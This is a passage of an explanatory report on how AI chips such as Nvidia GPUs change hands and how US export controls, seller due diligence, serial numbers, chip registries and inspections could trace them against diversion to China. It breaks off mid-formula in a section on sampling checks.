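# Tracing AI chips through resale: paper records and cryptographic chip identity

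## How do AI chips change hands, and what would it mean to trace one?

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100 and the B200. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips, mainly to keep them out of China, and it has revised the list of restricted models several times. The chips are shipped like ordinary goods, pass through companies in several countries, and can be resold by their owners. Some reach barred buyers. The research group Epoch AI added up allegations of diverted or missing chips and got a total equivalent to the computing power of almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025.

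Tracing a chip means establishing, months or years after its sale, which chip it is and what happened to it. One broad approach relies on paper records (now mostly electronic files), such as customer checks, invoices, shipping documents and serial numbers. The other relies on a secret key inside the chip, which lets the chip answer a challenge that no other chip could answer. Both approaches have to deal with the same sales channel.

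### From the designer to the second owner

Nvidia designs its chips, and contractors, many of them in Taiwan, manufacture them. In its filing with US securities regulators for the quarter to July 26, Nvidia (2026) divides its buyers into direct customers, who buy from the company itself, and indirect customers, who buy through direct customers. The direct customers include server manufacturers, distributors, cloud companies, AI developers and system integrators (firms that assemble complete installations). Cloud companies and AI developers also buy indirectly, as do ordinary enterprises and public bodies. Three direct customers accounted for 44% of Nvidia's revenue over the half-year.

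Most data center GPUs reach their users through intermediaries rather than directly from Nvidia, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling banned AI GPUs*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the sales channels. End customers may buy from Nvidia, from server makers such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Gigabyte and Super Micro, or through distributors and resellers. Distributors buy in bulk and supply resellers, and they rarely sell to end customers. Only a few distributors are large, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Resellers are harder to track because they are smaller, numerous and spread around the world.

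A GPU might take a long but ordinary route like this one. Nvidia sells it to a server builder, which installs it in a server with several others and sells the server to a distributor. The distributor sells the server to a reseller in, say, Malaysia, and the reseller sells it to a company that runs a data center there. Some years later, that company wants newer hardware and sells the server, whole or in pieces, to a second owner. This last sale is part of the secondary market, which includes every sale after the first end user's purchase. The GPU has now been sold five times, and Nvidia was a party only to the first sale. If a cloud company instead buys the GPU directly from Nvidia and keeps it until it is scrapped, there is only one sale.

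Nvidia's published figures are little help in locating chips because the company reports revenue by where its direct customers are headquartered. Of $96.2 billion for the quarter (which includes gaming and other products), $60.1 billion came from customers based in the United States, $27.0 billion from Taiwan and $7.9 billion from China including Hong Kong. Nvidia notes that the end customer and shipping location may be somewhere other than the direct customer's headquarters. The Taiwanese figure is presumably mostly sales to server manufacturers, whose products then go elsewhere.

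### What the export rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The agency is small for the job. For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration wants to give it $450 million and 1,077 staff, twice as many people as now work on export controls, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

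Covering the route above requires three kinds of event. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as a shipment out of the United States in any manner. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016) defines a reexport as a shipment of a covered item from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines a transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within a single foreign country. If the Malaysian operator sells its server to a Thai company that takes it to Thailand, that is a reexport. If it sells the server to another Malaysian company to run, that is a transfer, even if the server never leaves its rack.

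When goods pass through one country on their way to another, the regulations treat the shipment as an export or reexport to the final country, so sending a server to China by way of Malaysia counts as sending it to China.

Resale does not release a chip from the rules either. According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*, a US-origin item stays under the regulations "regardless of how many times it is reexported, transferred, or sold". Goods made abroad can come under them too, if they contain more than a set share of controlled US content, or if they are the direct product of certain US technology and are going to specified destinations. The direct-product provision matters for chips made in Taiwan. Whether an item under the regulations needs a license depends on its technical classification, the country it is going to, who will use it, and what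 they will use it for.

*Diversion* means moving a controlled chip to a place, user or use that the rules forbid. Accounts of diversion often mention shell companies and transshipment hubs. A *shell company* has little or no business of its own and hides the real buyer. A *transshipment hub* is a place through which goods pass on the way to another country. Most of the trade through these hubs is legitimate, so a diverted crate does not stand out. In a Florida case that Gerut describes, prosecutors alleged that two men used a fake real estate company in Tampa as a front for shipping Nvidia GPUs to China through Thailand and Malaysia, and told the court that 400 A100s reached China. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that diverted goods usually go first to a third country, such as Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, and from there to Russia or China.

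### Four questions about one chip

Tracing a particular GPU means establishing which chip it is, where it is, who holds it, and since when. These questions are separate in law and in practice. A reexport changes a chip's location, while an in-country transfer may change only its user. An inspector who finds an H100 in a Malaysian data center still doesn't know whether it is the one the seller declared for that site.

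Whether a chip was sold legally can depend on when it was sold. After the 2022 export controls, Nvidia designed the A800 to fall below the thresholds and sold it to Chinese customers; in late 2023 the US government restricted the A800 too, as Tom's Hardware recounts. An A800 in a Shanghai data center may therefore have been bought lawfully in the summer of 2023 or smuggled in the summer of 2024, and inspecting the hardware would not show which.

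To trace a chip on paper, people follow its serial number through invoices, bills of lading, warehouse logs and the end-user certificate (the buyer's signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what). The entries show who held the chip, where and when, but their accuracy depends on the honesty and care of the people who made them.

With cryptographic chip identity, a verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key. The signature identifies the chip, and the reply time limits how far away it can be. The signature cannot show who owns the chip, and the verifier can date a change only by storing the replies and comparing them over time.

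Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of documentation checks as "low" and that of location checks that use signed, timed replies as "high". The "high" rating deserves some caution because they also class that method as novel, meaning that nobody yet uses it to verify compliance with export controls.

### Die, board, server and rack

The word "chip" covers several nested objects, which manufacturers number separately. The smallest is the *die*, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A Blackwell GPU such as the B200 has two dies, joined by a very fast link into a single processor (TechRadar, *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*). The GPU sits on a *board*. Boards go into a *server*, and in the newest systems the servers are flat trays that slide into a *rack*, which the manufacturer may sell as one product.

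| Unit | What it is | Identifiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Die | Piece of silicon; one or two form a GPU | Software identifiers that belong to the whole GPU |
| Board | Circuit board carrying one or more GPUs | Serial number, on a label and in the device |
| Server or tray | Complete computer containing the boards | Server maker's serial number; position in the rack |
| Rack | Cabinet of trays, sometimes sold as a unit | Serial number of the chassis; part number for the model |

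The choice of unit matters because one line on an invoice can stand for 72 GPUs, or 144 GPU dies. The rack in Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* holds 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays. Supermicro sells a rack with the same layout, the *SuperServer SRS-GB200-NVL72*, under a single part number. Every rack of that model has the same part number, so the number does not identify a particular rack.

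Both a person and a computer can read a board's serial number. Nvidia (2023) explains in a guide that the number is on a bar-coded sticker near the card's bracket, and that it can also be read from the running device or, on some servers, from the small controller that manages the machine. But in the manual for its monitoring tool, Nvidia warns that several GPUs on one board might share a serial number, and recommends using the UUID to identify a GPU reliably. The UUID is unique to each GPU but isn't on any physical label, so an inspector can't check it by looking at the card.

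Software can also report a GPU's slot and the serial number of the chassis that contains it, according to Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide*. These values describe where the GPU is installed, so moving the board to another rack changes the chassis serial number that software reports but not the board's own serial number.

A cryptographic key also identifies a particular unit of hardware, which may not be the GPU. According to Nvidia's documentation for the switch system of a GB200 rack (the part that connects the GPUs to one another), each component that can sign has its own private key and a chain of certificates leading back to Nvidia. Nvidia ships the switch tray with such a key installed in a security chip. A valid signature from that tray identifies the tray but not the GPUs connected to it.

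Records at one level therefore cannot replace records at another. Tom's Hardware notes that individual accelerators become much harder to trace once they ship inside complete servers, and that US authorities have uncovered schemes in which companies removed the accelerators from servers after an inspection. A record of server serial numbers would still have been correct after the removal. To trace a GPU, somebody has to record which board and server it was in, and on what date, and do so again after every repair.

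### Why the first sale leaves the best record

The first sale usually involves a large company with a compliance department and often a border crossing. For a shipment out of the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must file the details electronically beforehand, and Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can all consult the filing. BIS treats it as a statement to the US government, so a false entry may itself be a violation. (Sellers also have duties to look into their customers.)

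Later sales produce much less paperwork. When one Malaysian company sells a server to another, nothing leaves the United States, so there is no American filing. A reexport from Malaysia to Thailand should leave customs records in both countries, but BIS depends on those governments for access to them. Even the first sale can be missing from American export records, because a server built in Taiwan and shipped directly to Malaysia was never exported from the United States, although US regulations may well cover it.

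Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert them. Foreign resellers remain liable under US law, but Avellar and Grunewald think that tracking who holds the chips inside a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because doing so requires access to the company's records and possibly inspections of its premises. They therefore see the documentary check mainly as a way to confirm that US companies and their overseas subsidiaries are not selling to prohibited customers.

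BIS has a cumulative count of the chips that went to each buyer, based on the quantities and end users listed in license applications and export filings. These records do not show what the buyer has in its data center today. Data Center Validated End Users are an exception. These operators have a special approval that requires them to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

A key inside the chip cannot identify it during shipping, because a GPU in a crate has no power and cannot sign anything. Avellar and Grunewald concede that location checks by timed reply give limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. Those are the stages that waybills and customs entries cover best. Once installed, the GPU can respond at any hour, provided its current operator lets the request through.

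## What do the rules ask sellers to check and record?

Suppose a US server maker sells 64 servers, with eight B200 GPUs in each, to a company in Malaysia. By the time the servers reach a data center, the sale should have left a series of records, most of which Avellar and Grunewald include in their procedure for checking export documents:

1. The seller works out the product's Export Control Classification Number, which determines the controls that apply. A chip like the B200 falls under 3A090.a. A server containing it falls under 4A090.a or a number with a ".z" ending, such as 5A992.z.
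2. The seller establishes whether the shipment needs a license. If it does, the seller applies to BIS. If a license exception covers the shipment, the seller keeps the paperwork for the exception. If neither applies, the exporter enters the symbol "NLR" in the export filing, which, as BIS defines it, certifies that no license is required.
3. The buyer signs an end-user certificate.
4. The buyer sends a purchase order and the seller a commercial invoice, with the goods, quantities and parties.
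5. The exporter or its freight forwarder files the shipment details electronically. When the government's system accepts the filing, it issues a transaction number as proof.
6. The carrier issues an air waybill, or a bill of lading if the goods go by sea, and its tracking system logs the journey.
7. The warehouse or data center in Malaysia records what arrived.

A reviewer can then compare the parties, quantities and destinations in all these papers with those on the license. BIS has the authority to do this, but Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically it does. They would trace only a random sample of chips, because tracing every chip isn't feasible. They expect the check to work only against diverters of low to moderate sophistication.

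One weakness is that several of the documents repeat what the buyer told the seller. If the Malaysian company is lying about its plans, the certificate, invoice and export filing can all agree and still be wrong about where the servers will end up. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in a Los Angeles case described shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore whose papers appeared valid when the goods left the United States.

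### When does a seller "know"?

Many of the rules apply only if the seller has *knowledge* of a forbidden destination, user or use. The regulations define knowledge of a circumstance to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Investigators may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning others.

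BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* sets out the procedure a seller should follow. The seller first looks for red flags. If it sees none, it may rely on what the customer has told it without verifying it, unless another provision expressly requires it to. If there is a red flag, the seller must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, and then reconsider everything it has learned. It may go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a license application. A seller that proceeds with the red flag unexplained risks being found to have had "knowledge" in the legal sense.

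This could tempt a seller to learn as little as possible, so BIS also forbids *self-blinding*. For example, a company may not tell its sales staff to keep customers from discussing what they want the product for. BIS warns that a policy of avoiding bad information would not protect the company and would usually count against it. Because a company can be liable for what a single employee knew, it needs a way for salespeople to report doubts to a responsible senior official. Lacking one may itself amount to self-blinding.

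This BIS guidance includes a statement that it does not change or interpret the regulations, although a seller who ignores the guidance may still violate them. BIS (2004) proposed a rule that would have deleted that statement and built the red flags into a safe harbor for exporters, but the statement is still in the guidance.

By late 2025 the supplement's list had grown to 29 red flags. Many are old and general, such as a small bakery ordering lasers, a customer turning down routine installation, or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. A newer one covers orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, and BIS mentions advanced computing products as a case where the seller would normally know who that is. A server maker therefore has a red flag to resolve if it ships to a distributor without asking who the customer is.

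### Eleven red flags for AI chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dated May 13, added a list of eleven red flags specifically for AI chips. The flags cover five different things.

Two of them concern the customer's history. One applies to a customer that received no advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, and the other to a customer that did but has received many more since. Four concern whether the order is for a real business: a residential address with no other site for the chips, little or no online presence (or suspicious differences between the English and other versions of a website), a consignee whose business has no use for many chips, and an end user whose premises are a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.

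Another two red flags concern ownership and connections. The seller should worry if it can't establish where the chips will be installed or where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, or if the customer's address matches or resembles that of a party on a US government screening list. A purchaser's address in a country for which the chips need a license is also a red flag. The last two concern use. The data center may be unable to confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers, or a cloud provider may be unable to confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

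BIS also gives seven due-diligence actions for new customers and for cloud providers, especially outside a group of mostly allied countries:

1. Check when the customer was incorporated, and in particular whether this was after October 2022.
2. Check whether any party has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
3. Check that the end use and end user make sense, for example that the customer's business fits the order.
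4. Tell the customer that the goods are under US export rules and which destinations need a license.
5. Ask for an end-user certificate that covers every party to the transaction and rules out certain military-intelligence and weapons uses.
6. Ask the data center to confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that it can run the servers.
7. Find out whether the data center can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips.

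BIS believes sites at or above 10 megawatts deserve extra scrutiny because they could provide a lot of computing power for training AI models on behalf of companies from countries of concern. An eight-GPU B200 server draws roughly 14 kilowatts at full load, so 10 megawatts would run around 700 of them. The 64 servers in the example need less than one megawatt. A diverter who spreads orders over several small sites would stay below the threshold.

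Much of this is advice. BIS calls a visit to the data center, or a check by an independent certified auditor, a "best practice", and it invites companies that already use customer certificates to consider whether to add its further suggestions. These include a list of information to collect, which covers addresses, headquarters, the name of the next customer if the buyer plans to resell, and the items with their classification numbers, but not serial numbers.

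### The same red flags on two buyers

Consider two imaginary Malaysian companies, each of which orders the 64 servers in order to divert them.

The first is a new shell company. It gives its director's apartment as its address and has no website. It wants the servers delivered to a freight forwarder, claims it will use them itself, and won't say who owns it or which data center will house them.

The second is a well-prepared front, set up in 2023 as an AI cloud company and owned on paper by a local nominee. It has its own office and a decent website in two languages. It names a real data center, which confirms in writing that it has the power and space. The front company also certifies that none of its users are Chinese companies.

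| BIS red flag | New shell | Prepared front |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advanced chips before October 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| Chips before October 2022, then a large increase | No | No |
| Residential address, no other site | Yes | No |
| Little online presence or mismatched websites | Yes | No |
| Installation site or parent's headquarters unknown | Yes | No |
| Consignee with no use for many chips | Yes | No |
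| Address shared with or similar to a listed party's | No | No |
| End user without distinct premises | Yes | No |
| Purchaser in a country in the listed license groups | No | No |
| Data center can't confirm power, cooling and space | Yes | No |
| Cloud provider can't confirm its users aren't Chinese | No | No |
| **Total** | **7** | **1** |

The shell company's total is somewhat inflated, because the apartment and the missing data center each raise two red flags. Still, no careful seller would ship to this company, since its refusal to name a parent would be enough to stop the sale.

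The front company triggers only the red flag for having no purchases before October 2022, which it can easily explain because it didn't exist then. An honest Malaysian cloud start-up founded in 2023 would trigger the same flag and give the same explanation. The front's organizers could instead buy an older company that already had some AI chips, but a big order would then trigger the red flag for a large increase in purchases. Any customer whose purchases have grown much since 2022 triggers one of these two flags, and that must include most customers in this industry. The two flags are therefore good reasons to ask questions but weak evidence of diversion.

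The due-diligence actions are a bit more useful. A search of the front company's ownership might identify who is behind the nominee, and a visit to the data center might reveal that nobody there expects 64 servers. Avellar and Grunewald write that sellers' existing checks mostly consist of collecting documents and basic company information. For high-risk sales, they propose that sellers also collect the names of beneficial owners, directors and major shareholders and screen them against government lists, probably using commercial software that maps corporate connections. They rate this as moderately effective. The software can miss a well-hidden owner if its data are incomplete or old, and a check before the sale can't show what happens to the servers afterwards.

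### Liability and records after a resale

Formally, every later seller has similar duties. BIS can by itself impose civil penalties on foreign resellers. A criminal case is harder because the Justice Department has to obtain an indictment and then get the defendant extradited.

Suppose the Malaysian buyer is honest this time, and after a year it sells 20 of its 64 servers to a second company, which sells them to a third, which sends them to China. The server maker has broken no rule unless it had knowledge that diversion was planned. The ban on self-blinding stops it from shutting out information that would normally reach it, but doesn't require it to keep tracking the servers. The first buyer is in much the same position regarding the third company, which it may never have heard of. Each seller has to examine only its own transaction, so the server maker, which has the largest compliance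 department, checks only the first sale.

BIS's 2025 guidance contains a partial remedy, in which sellers can ask each customer to promise to comply with the regulations and to pass the requirements on to its own customers. This gives an honest reseller a clear instruction and may help prove that a dishonest one acted knowingly. But it doesn't give the server maker or BIS a copy of the paperwork from later sales.

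A seller may encounter a diverted server again if its new owner asks for help with it. BIS treats uncertainty about an item's license history as a red flag in requests to install, service or upgrade the item, as well as in new orders.

The ordinary rules also don't require the owner to keep a current list of what it has. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general recordkeeping provision, § 762.2(a), does not cover inventory logs. In the example, there should be records that 64 servers arrived and that 20 were later sold, but the company doesn't have to keep a log showing which 44 are in its racks today. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could require such logs from other operators, as it already does from Data Center Validated End Users. They were describing the rules as of September 2026. BIS amended several parts of the regulations in November, including the one on recordkeeping.

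### What changed in 2026

The first change made some exports to China easier. Since January 15, BIS has reviewed license applications for certain advanced chips going to China and Macau case by case, with strict conditions, instead of presuming it would refuse them (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). President Trump had announced the easing in December 2025 for Nvidia's H200 and similar products. The chips must undergo laboratory testing in the United States, and a 25 percent tariff applies on entry, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). An H200 in Shanghai may now be there lawfully, so its location alone doesn't prove diversion.

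The second step clarified an existing requirement that affects Chinese companies' operations in third countries. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the company itself is. The requirement dates from November 2023. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added on June 17 that the requirement covers servers and other products containing the chips.

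The confusion came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses for these chips worldwide. That rule absorbed the 2023 requirement into a different section of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, companies could wonder whether the older requirement still applied. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) report in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the Government Accountability Office added to the confusion on May 12, 2026, when it decided that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a "rule" that BIS should have submitted to Congress. They advise sellers to check the corporate structure and headquarters of both the customer and the end user. Whether the prepared front needs a license on that ground depends on who owns it, which it has taken care to hide.

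Until further notice, BIS's guidance also let "bona fide operators" of data centers continue to use, store, dispose of and service chips they already had. BIS did not define "bona fide operators".

The third and largest change came with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. It formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements.

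Before November, the exporter could enter "NLR" and ship the 64 servers if it believed that the Malaysian buyer had no Chinese parent and planned no forbidden use. Now it has to apply for a license first, so BIS sees the parties and the stated end use in advance and can refuse. The requirement also covers reexports and in-country transfers, including a sale from one Malaysian company to another, which used to leave no American record. However, BIS will examine much the same documents the seller did, and someone who plans to divert the servers is unlikely to apply for permission to resell them. The exemption also gives a front company a reason to present itself as American.

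Under the same rule, selling computing time can require a license even if the chips stay where they are. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Sellers now need a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip capability. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. Data centers that are linked and work as one are counted together. The rule makes an exception for commercial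 recommender systems, such as those of online stores.

The rule also covers changes after delivery. If a data center bought its chips for permitted customers and later starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds whether or not the current holder was party to the original sale. BIS now describes due diligence on customers, including their indirect ownership, as a required part of complying with this control, which is firmer than most of the May 2025 language.

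### BIS's resources and the idea of private auditors

More license requirements mean more applications for BIS's small staff to read. The administration's plan to double the staff to 1,077 implies that about 540 people now cover every controlled product and destination. Avellar and Grunewald blame the agency's enforcement problems largely on a small budget and outdated technology, and doubt that the requested $450 million would fully meet its needs.

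For this reason they want BIS to accredit private auditors to do part of the checking. Grunewald proposed this with Onni Aarne in March 2026, and no such system exists yet. Auditors could trace a sample of chips through the export documents, inspect data centers, and confirm that sellers had investigated their customers. For each customer that bought more than a set number of chips in a year, the seller would submit a report in a standard format from an accredited auditor or screening service. The report would list the owners, the sites, the intended use, and any red flags and how the seller resolved them. BIS's computers would compare the reports with licenses and shipment records to find any that were missing or didn't match, and its officers would read the high-risk cases.

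Avellar and Grunewald leave open how many chips would trigger a report, and they acknowledge that a seller who wants to avoid scrutiny could fail to report a customer who had passed the threshold. Automatically comparing reports with shipment records should catch some of these omissions, but this would work best for exports from the United States, since servers shipped directly from Taiwan have no American filing to compare. Export filings are also confidential, so BIS would have to build a secure way for auditors to see them.

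If sellers choose and pay their auditors, as companies generally do for their financial accounts, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one, so BIS would need to spot-check auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Even an honest auditor can be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of customer checks as moderately effective, meaning that a sophisticated adversary can find a way around them. The rating is their own judgment, since nobody has tested the system. An auditor who reviewed the sale to the prepared front would find a complete file with one red flag and a reasonable explanation for it. To do better than the seller, the auditor would have to look outside the file, in Malaysian company registers or at the data center itself.

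## What can a serial number prove?

Once an auditor reaches the data center, something has to connect the hardware in the racks with the paperwork, and that is usually a serial number. Take one of the 512 GPUs in the order for 64 servers. With complete records, an auditor could find its number in four places:

1. Nvidia's shipping record shows that the board with this number went to the server maker.
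2. The server maker's build record shows which server the board went into. An ordinary bill of materials lists only the parts that a model contains, so the trace needs a version with the serial number of every part in every unit.
3. The reseller's invoice or packing list shows that this server went to the Malaysian buyer.
4. The board in the data center has a label with the number on it.

The auditor can follow these records forward to test whether the buyer still has the GPU, or backward to find out who let go of a GPU found in the wrong country.

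Each link can fail. Nvidia and the server maker have commercial reasons to count expensive parts carefully, so the first record is probably accurate, but it only covers delivery to the server maker. The build record goes out of date as soon as a technician replaces a board without noting the new number. The invoice may give only the model and quantity, and BIS's suggested list of information to collect doesn't include serial numbers. A dishonest reseller can also list the correct numbers and deliver the servers to somebody else. At the last link, someone can copy the label or move it to another board.

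Anyone who has handled a board or its paperwork can copy down the serial number, so if an inspector finds the expected number on a board in Malaysia, this proves only that somebody there knew it. Attestation, in which the chip answers a challenge with a secret key, is meant to solve this problem. A wrong or missing number is more informative because an honest operator should be able to explain it. Backward traces require access to the GPU that turned up in Shanghai, but they are also fairly reliable, since that GPU is the real one and still has its number stored inside, even if someone has peeled off the label.

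### Labels and readouts

In the manual for its monitoring tool, Nvidia describes the stored serial number as unique, unchangeable and identical to the one on the board. An inspector can read it from the running device or the server's management controller, although Nvidia says in its 2023 guide that some controllers can't list GPU serial numbers. A sample readout in the guide shows the same serial number for a baseboard and a GPU. This may be placeholder data, but anyone compiling a list of chips would have to specify which part each number belongs to.

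A readout is harder to fake than a sticker because it needs a working device. However, the number reaches the inspector's screen through software that the data center's operator controls, so the screen may show a false number even if the one in the chip can't be changed.

Diverters had apparently exploited both weaknesses by late 2024, when Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. *US' commerce dept asks Nvidia to probe how chips ended up*, a Reuters story in Business Standard, summarizes The Information's reporting. Some customers had copied the serial numbers of servers they bought from Super Micro and attached them to other servers. In some cases, smugglers had altered the numbers in the servers' operating systems. Five people involved in smuggling said they had so far evaded detection in Super Micro's inspections. Their accounts are anonymous, and people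 who were caught would have been less likely to talk to a reporter, so the accounts don't show how often the checks failed.

An inspector can make copying harder by comparing several numbers with the original record. If that record includes the GPU's UUID as well as its serial number, a copied label won't be enough to pass the check, because the UUID isn't on any label. But a diverter who once had the real GPU could have read its UUID too.

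### Chip registries

All these comparisons depend on a trustworthy list. A chip registry is a central record of each chip's identifier, owner and location. Two proposals from 2023 describe most of the idea.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a "chip owner directory" to verify rules on training large AI models, possibly under an international agreement. The directory would begin at the factory. At the time, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at the 14-nanometer level or below, so monitors could count the output and follow the wafers through cutting and packaging. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. When a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its identifier to that owner, who would have to report any later resale or damage. Random inspections would check whether the entries were still correct. Shavit acknowledged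 that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold and that governments might be unable to find them.

The second proposal was specifically about smuggling. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald argued that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips should be. They recommended that BIS collect this data by requiring reports under a license it would normally approve, as it already did for certain high-performance computers. Owners would report any chip they resold, lost or destroyed. Every two weeks, BIS would pick entries at random and demand to see those chips.

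Fist and Grunewald guessed that smugglers would get hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, controlled chips into China in 2023. By June 2025, they thought smuggling had probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" the controls (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, CNAS, 2025).

A registry could also list clusters of chips. One 2025 proposal for an international agreement would require operators to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary eight-GPU servers. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculated that two clusters just small enough to avoid registration, costing about $1.6 million together, could train a model above the proposal's limit if connected over the internet. Rahman recommends tracking the chips as well. A cluster threshold would also make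 export enforcement harder, because a broker could avoid registration by keeping diverted servers in small lots.

In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described a registry as something BIS could set up. They want it to cover sales between foreign countries as well as US exports, but they doubt every government would cooperate. BIS's November rule may help a little, because BIS could attach reporting conditions to the licenses that sellers now need for Malaysia and four other countries.

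The registry would begin as a list of what owners claim. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls already depend on someone being able to check end users after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but don't provide the means to do so. A registry wouldn't provide them either unless someone inspected the chips.

### Inspections, video and random returns

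The table below compares five of the methods that Avellar and Grunewald describe for checking where chips are. They rate each method by how reliably it would detect a violation by three kinds of adversary: well-resourced entities linked to a state, companies that buy through shells or intermediaries, and firms set up to broker forbidden sales. "High" means all three kinds of adversary would find the method difficult to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated adversary could evade it, and "low" means a moderately resourced one could evade it without help.

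| Method | Rating | Access to the site | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export documents | Low | None | Forged papers, hidden owners |
| On-site inspection | High | Full | Cost and labor; staged equipment |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Mainly to install cameras | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Remote, with staff help | Staged or AI-generated video |
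| Random return of named chips | High | None, but the owner gives up the chip for a few days | Replicas, swapped serial numbers |

Before an on-site inspection, the company would submit its license, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and an inventory with serial numbers. The inspectors would then count the chips, check a random sample of serial numbers against the inventory, and take photographs with the time and location attached. Such a visit can reveal a problem even without serial numbers or a good registry, for example if a company has bought thousands of GPUs but its building has room or power for only a few hundred.

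The "high" rating for on-site inspection seems generous if the inspector mostly reads labels. Avellar and Grunewald themselves cite the 2026 Super Micro indictment, in which prosecutors allege that the defendants passed off non-working replica servers with copied labels as the real ones. They recommend that inspectors check the identity of the company's representatives, look for tampered stickers and test whether the equipment works. They also suggest using serial numbers for screening, then confirming the result by attestation from a running chip. An inspection that included all these checks might deserve the rating.

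Video is cheaper, and inspectors in other fields have used it for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. For data centers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that sign their footage and placing each one in another's view. For a walkthrough, the auditor would tell a staff member with a camera where to go, which rack to open and what code to hold up. Unpredictable instructions make it harder to substitute a recording or a synthetic feed, but the auditor still can't touch anything.

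*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count the chips in each declared data center once, then leave permanent cameras to check that none are removed. If the first count is right and the cameras work, the inspectors don't have to identify each chip again. Governments might grant the necessary access under a treaty, but a commercial operator would probably resist.

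For a random return, BIS picks serial numbers from the registry and tells the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, typically within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there check each chip and send it back. A late or missing chip leads to an investigation. Avellar and Grunewald want owners to use a company such as FedEx or DHL, whose records show where the package came from. Flights from China to Southeast Asia take only a few hours, so a single smuggled chip could still be flown back in time, but doing this repeatedly would be risky and awkward. Staff would also need training to spot replicas and swapped numbers.

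Operators already pull GPUs out of working servers when hardware fails, though they may not like doing so. Fist and Grunewald estimated in the CNAS paper that about 5% of A100s would fail each year in heavy use. A later study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, found that operators replaced only about 0.45% a year, or nine in every 2,000. Even at that lower rate, a BIS recall of one chip in 2,000 each year would add only one removal to every nine that operators already make. The disruption would be larger where one board carries several GPUs, because the owner might have to send them all.

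### How many checks are enough?

If a share *f* of the chips on a list is missing, the probability that *n* random checks include at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

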